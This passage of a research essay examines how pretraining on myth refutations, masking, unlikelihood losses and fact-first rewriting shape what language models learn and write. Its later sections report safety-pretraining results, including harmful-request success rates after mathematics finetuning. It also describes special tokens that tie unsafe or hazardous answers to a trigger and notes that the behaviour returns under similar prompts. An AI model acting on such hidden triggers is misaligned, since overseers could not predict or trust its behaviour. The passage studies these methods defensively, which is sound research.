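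The researchers measured the toxicity of each model's continuations of 2,000 prompts. To measure recognition, they trained a linear classifier to separate toxic from harmless comments using the model's hidden states. The original model wrote the least toxic text but was worst at recognising toxicity. Ordinary training on the Reddit text made the output much more toxic. The models trained with the two new losses wrote far less toxic text than the ordinarily trained model and recognised toxicity better. These advantages remained after a later round of instruction finetuning.

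The recognition result is encouraging for refutations. The model still learned about the toxic sentences when it was not rewarded for writing them, so the losses on the surrounding text must have been enough. Training on the harmless Reddit sentences alone brought no improvement, so the model needed the toxic ones in its context.

On harmless Reddit text that the models had not trained on, the model trained with the unlikelihood loss had a perplexity of 17.91, compared with 17.14 for the masked model and 17.41 for the ordinarily trained one. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.) Penalising toxic comments apparently made the model worse at predicting harmless comments that resemble them. A penalty on health myths might similarly make a model worse at writing about health.

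Masking doesn't fully prevent toxic output either. In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, the masked model got steadily better at recognizing toxic text as the number of those tokens grew, but its output also became a little more toxic.

### Learning about authors without naming them

The second experiment more closely resembles a debunking page. Wang and colleagues finetuned OLMo 1B on short texts about invented authors and labelled every author's name as risky. In a text that opens "Roshni Rahman is best known for", training doesn't reward the model for writing the name, but the model must use the name to predict the genre. The name stands in for the myth, and the facts about the author for the refutation. The researchers then asked the model questions that contained the names.

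| Training | Answers that include a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The masked model learned most of the facts and almost never wrote a name, even though nothing penalised it for doing so. (The untrained model's figure is high because it copies names from the questions.) Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the reward for a token can be enough to discourage it. Pronouns may have helped, because the models were still trained to write "she" and "his" and so had another way to start a sentence. A model also needs something to write in place of a myth, and a correction that gives the true figure would supply it.

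The tradeoff was that the model gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers. The test was also easier than one using a popular myth would be, because no other text had trained the model to write these names.

### Finding the false spans

False claims are harder to find than toxic words or authors' names because they look much like true ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) show how much label quality matters even for medical content, which is easier to identify. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep them from learning medicine by masking the loss on medical tokens. In some models, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost little elsewhere. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels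 on about 11 percent of tokens, and raising that error rate even slightly made the filtering much less effective.

Their classifier worked better when it used the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computing term. A classifier for myths would need the words on both sides even more, because when a page opens with the myth, the best evidence that the opening sentence is false comes after it. The classifier can use that evidence because the causal mask applies only to the model being trained.

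A classifier could still confuse stating a claim with endorsing it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes *HarmFormer*, a classifier that sorts web pages into safe, topical and toxic. Most of the pages it wrongly flagged reported on harmful content. A classifier that made this mistake with a debunking page might label the whole page as misinformation. Masking would then drop "This is a myth" from the training loss along with the myth, and an unlikelihood loss would train the model not to write the correction.

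Negation makes the unlikelihood loss riskier still. In "People do not use only 10 percent of their brains", the number completes a true sentence, so penalising it discourages the model from stating a truth. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021), an early use of this loss on negated sentences, avoided the problem by putting the original sentence before its negated copy. The researchers gave BERT, a model that fills in blanks, pairs such as "Humans have a rational soul" and "Humans do not have a rational ___", and penalised "soul" in the blank. The penalised word would always make the second sentence contradict the first. On negated factual queries, such as who did not develop iOS, BERT's average error fell from about 9 percent to 4 percent. The method did poorly without the first sentence.

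### What masking leaves behind

Even perfect labels may not be enough, because a masked token still affects later predictions. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about a tenth of the words in a training set with wrong words that fitted the preceding text, then masked the loss at those positions. Masking undid none of the damage, measured as extra loss on clean text. When they kept the loss at every position and added a marker to the model's input at each wrong word, they undid about 40 percent of the damage. The wrong words did more harm by misleading later predictions than by serving as targets.

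A refutation is a milder case than the wrong words Yuan and colleagues put into existing text, because "This is a myth" fits the claim before it. In their texts, the original words that followed often didn't fit the replacement. When they chose wrong words that did suit the continuation, making them more predictable slightly reduced the harm those words did as context. Their measure also covers text in general, so it doesn't show whether a model repeats one particular error.

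Rathi and Radford found another sign that models learn something from masked text. When they finetuned their models on medicine to restore the missing ability, those trained with the placeholder needed about four times as much text as those trained with masking. Retaining some knowledge is a weakness if the aim is to keep it out, but it may be an advantage for a myth, since the model should be able to recognise the claim.

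Masking one statement of a claim would probably do little if the surrounding text kept asserting it. In a text that endorses the myth, every sentence that relies on it would need a label. Otherwise the model would still learn the myth from sentences like "Our course unlocks the other 90 percent."

A model may also need to state the myth. If someone asked for common misconceptions about the brain, a model that had never been trained to write the 10 percent claim could struggle to answer. The classifier could allow for this by labelling the claim as risky only when no earlier text warns that it is false. The model would then learn to write "10 percent" after "A common myth says that people use only" but would have no direct training to write it after "People use only" without a warning.

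### Rewriting the refutation instead

Putting the fact first requires no change to the loss. The table compares the options, using the same assumed probabilities and overlaps as the earlier calculation of how training on each wording changes the probability of "10 percent" after the bare opening.

| Treatment of the page | Push on "10 percent" after "People use only" | Where the page trains the model to write the myth |
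|---|---|---|
| Leave it myth-first | 0.9 | After the bare opening |
| Mask the myth tokens | 0 | Nowhere |
| Apply the unlikelihood loss | −0.1 | Nowhere |
| Put the fact and a warning first | 0.06 to 0.27 | After the warning |
| Put the negation inside the sentence | 0.81 | After "People do not use only" |

Masking the myth in the loss does more than a fact-first rewrite to reduce how much the model learns to write the myth, but the rewrite preserves the model's ability to name it. Anyone who publishes a page can also use the rewrite, whereas only a developer can change the loss. Under these assumptions, moving the negation inside the sentence helps least.

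Rewriting on this scale is feasible. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes a pipeline in which Llama 3.3 70B rewrote every document in a starting pool of web text and a classifier then filtered the results. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) found that rewriting a set of finetuning instructions and answers usually preserved or improved benchmark scores, although some rewriting methods lowered the average. But a model rewriting a refutation may itself treat the myth as true and drop the correction.

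Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied a similar rule to harmful text. They had a model rewrite unsafe web pages so that an explanation or disclaimer came before any sensitive idea and each sentence was safe when read alone. If the rule instead required each sentence to be true when read alone, "People use only 10 percent of their brains" would fail, and both the fact-first and the negated wordings would pass. They then pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures, finetuned them on mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

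| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education texts | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues found that deleting the unsafe pages made the model less safe than leaving them in, and that rewriting them made it safer. This favours keeping refutations in some form. However, they did not compare rewrites that put the explanation first with rewrites that put it last, so the order may not have contributed to the gain in safety.

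They also scattered a warning token through unsafe text, at 5 percent of positions. With these tokens in pretraining, the success rate fell to about 8 percent. Adding them only during finetuning left it at about 30 percent. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) uses a token in a related way, training a model to give hazardous answers when the token is present and to refuse when it is absent.

Behaviour trained in one context can also appear in similar contexts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that tied unsafe behaviour to a special "quarantine" token, then finetuned it on dangerous advice with that token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave bad advice in 21 percent of tests, compared with 49 percent for a model not trained on those documents. But prompts that resembled the finetuning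 prompts brought some of the behaviour back, and the method did not work reliably in a smaller and a larger model. Similarly, a model that learns a myth after the words "a common myth says" could repeat it in response to prompts with similar wording.

### Corrected and labelled falsehoods

Two finetuning experiments used false claims instead of harmful text. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,611 false claims with corrections, marked each claim as false and mixed them with about 30,000 ordinary questions and answers. Across four models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, average TruthfulQA scores rose from 40.1 to 52.5 percent. The rejection rate for 200 new false claims rose from 45.8 to 76.0 percent. A model trained only on health claims still rejected 61.8 percent of political ones and 68.5 percent of scientific ones.

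The gains are large, but Raza and colleagues compared the finetuned models with the originals, not with models trained only on the ordinary questions. The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Adding more labelled falsehoods eventually stopped helping. For one model, raising their share of the mixture from 10 to 20 percent lowered its general knowledge score from 57.1 to 55.2 percent and slightly lowered its TruthfulQA score.

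Tian and Rizoiu made a more direct comparison with their bushfire posts. They trained copies of a model on the false posts, on corrected versions of the same posts or on neutral text in the same positions. In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the false posts asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 answers after the corrected posts and 1 after the neutral text. By this measure, correcting the posts worked about as well as replacing them with neutral text. The researchers also asked each model how many people the police had charged over deliberate fires, and checked whether its answer fell on the right side of two thresholds. The answers failed 90 percent of these checks after the false posts, 71 percent after the neutral text and 50 percent after the corrected posts. Here the corrected posts worked better than neutral text, although none of the models gave the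 true figure of 24.
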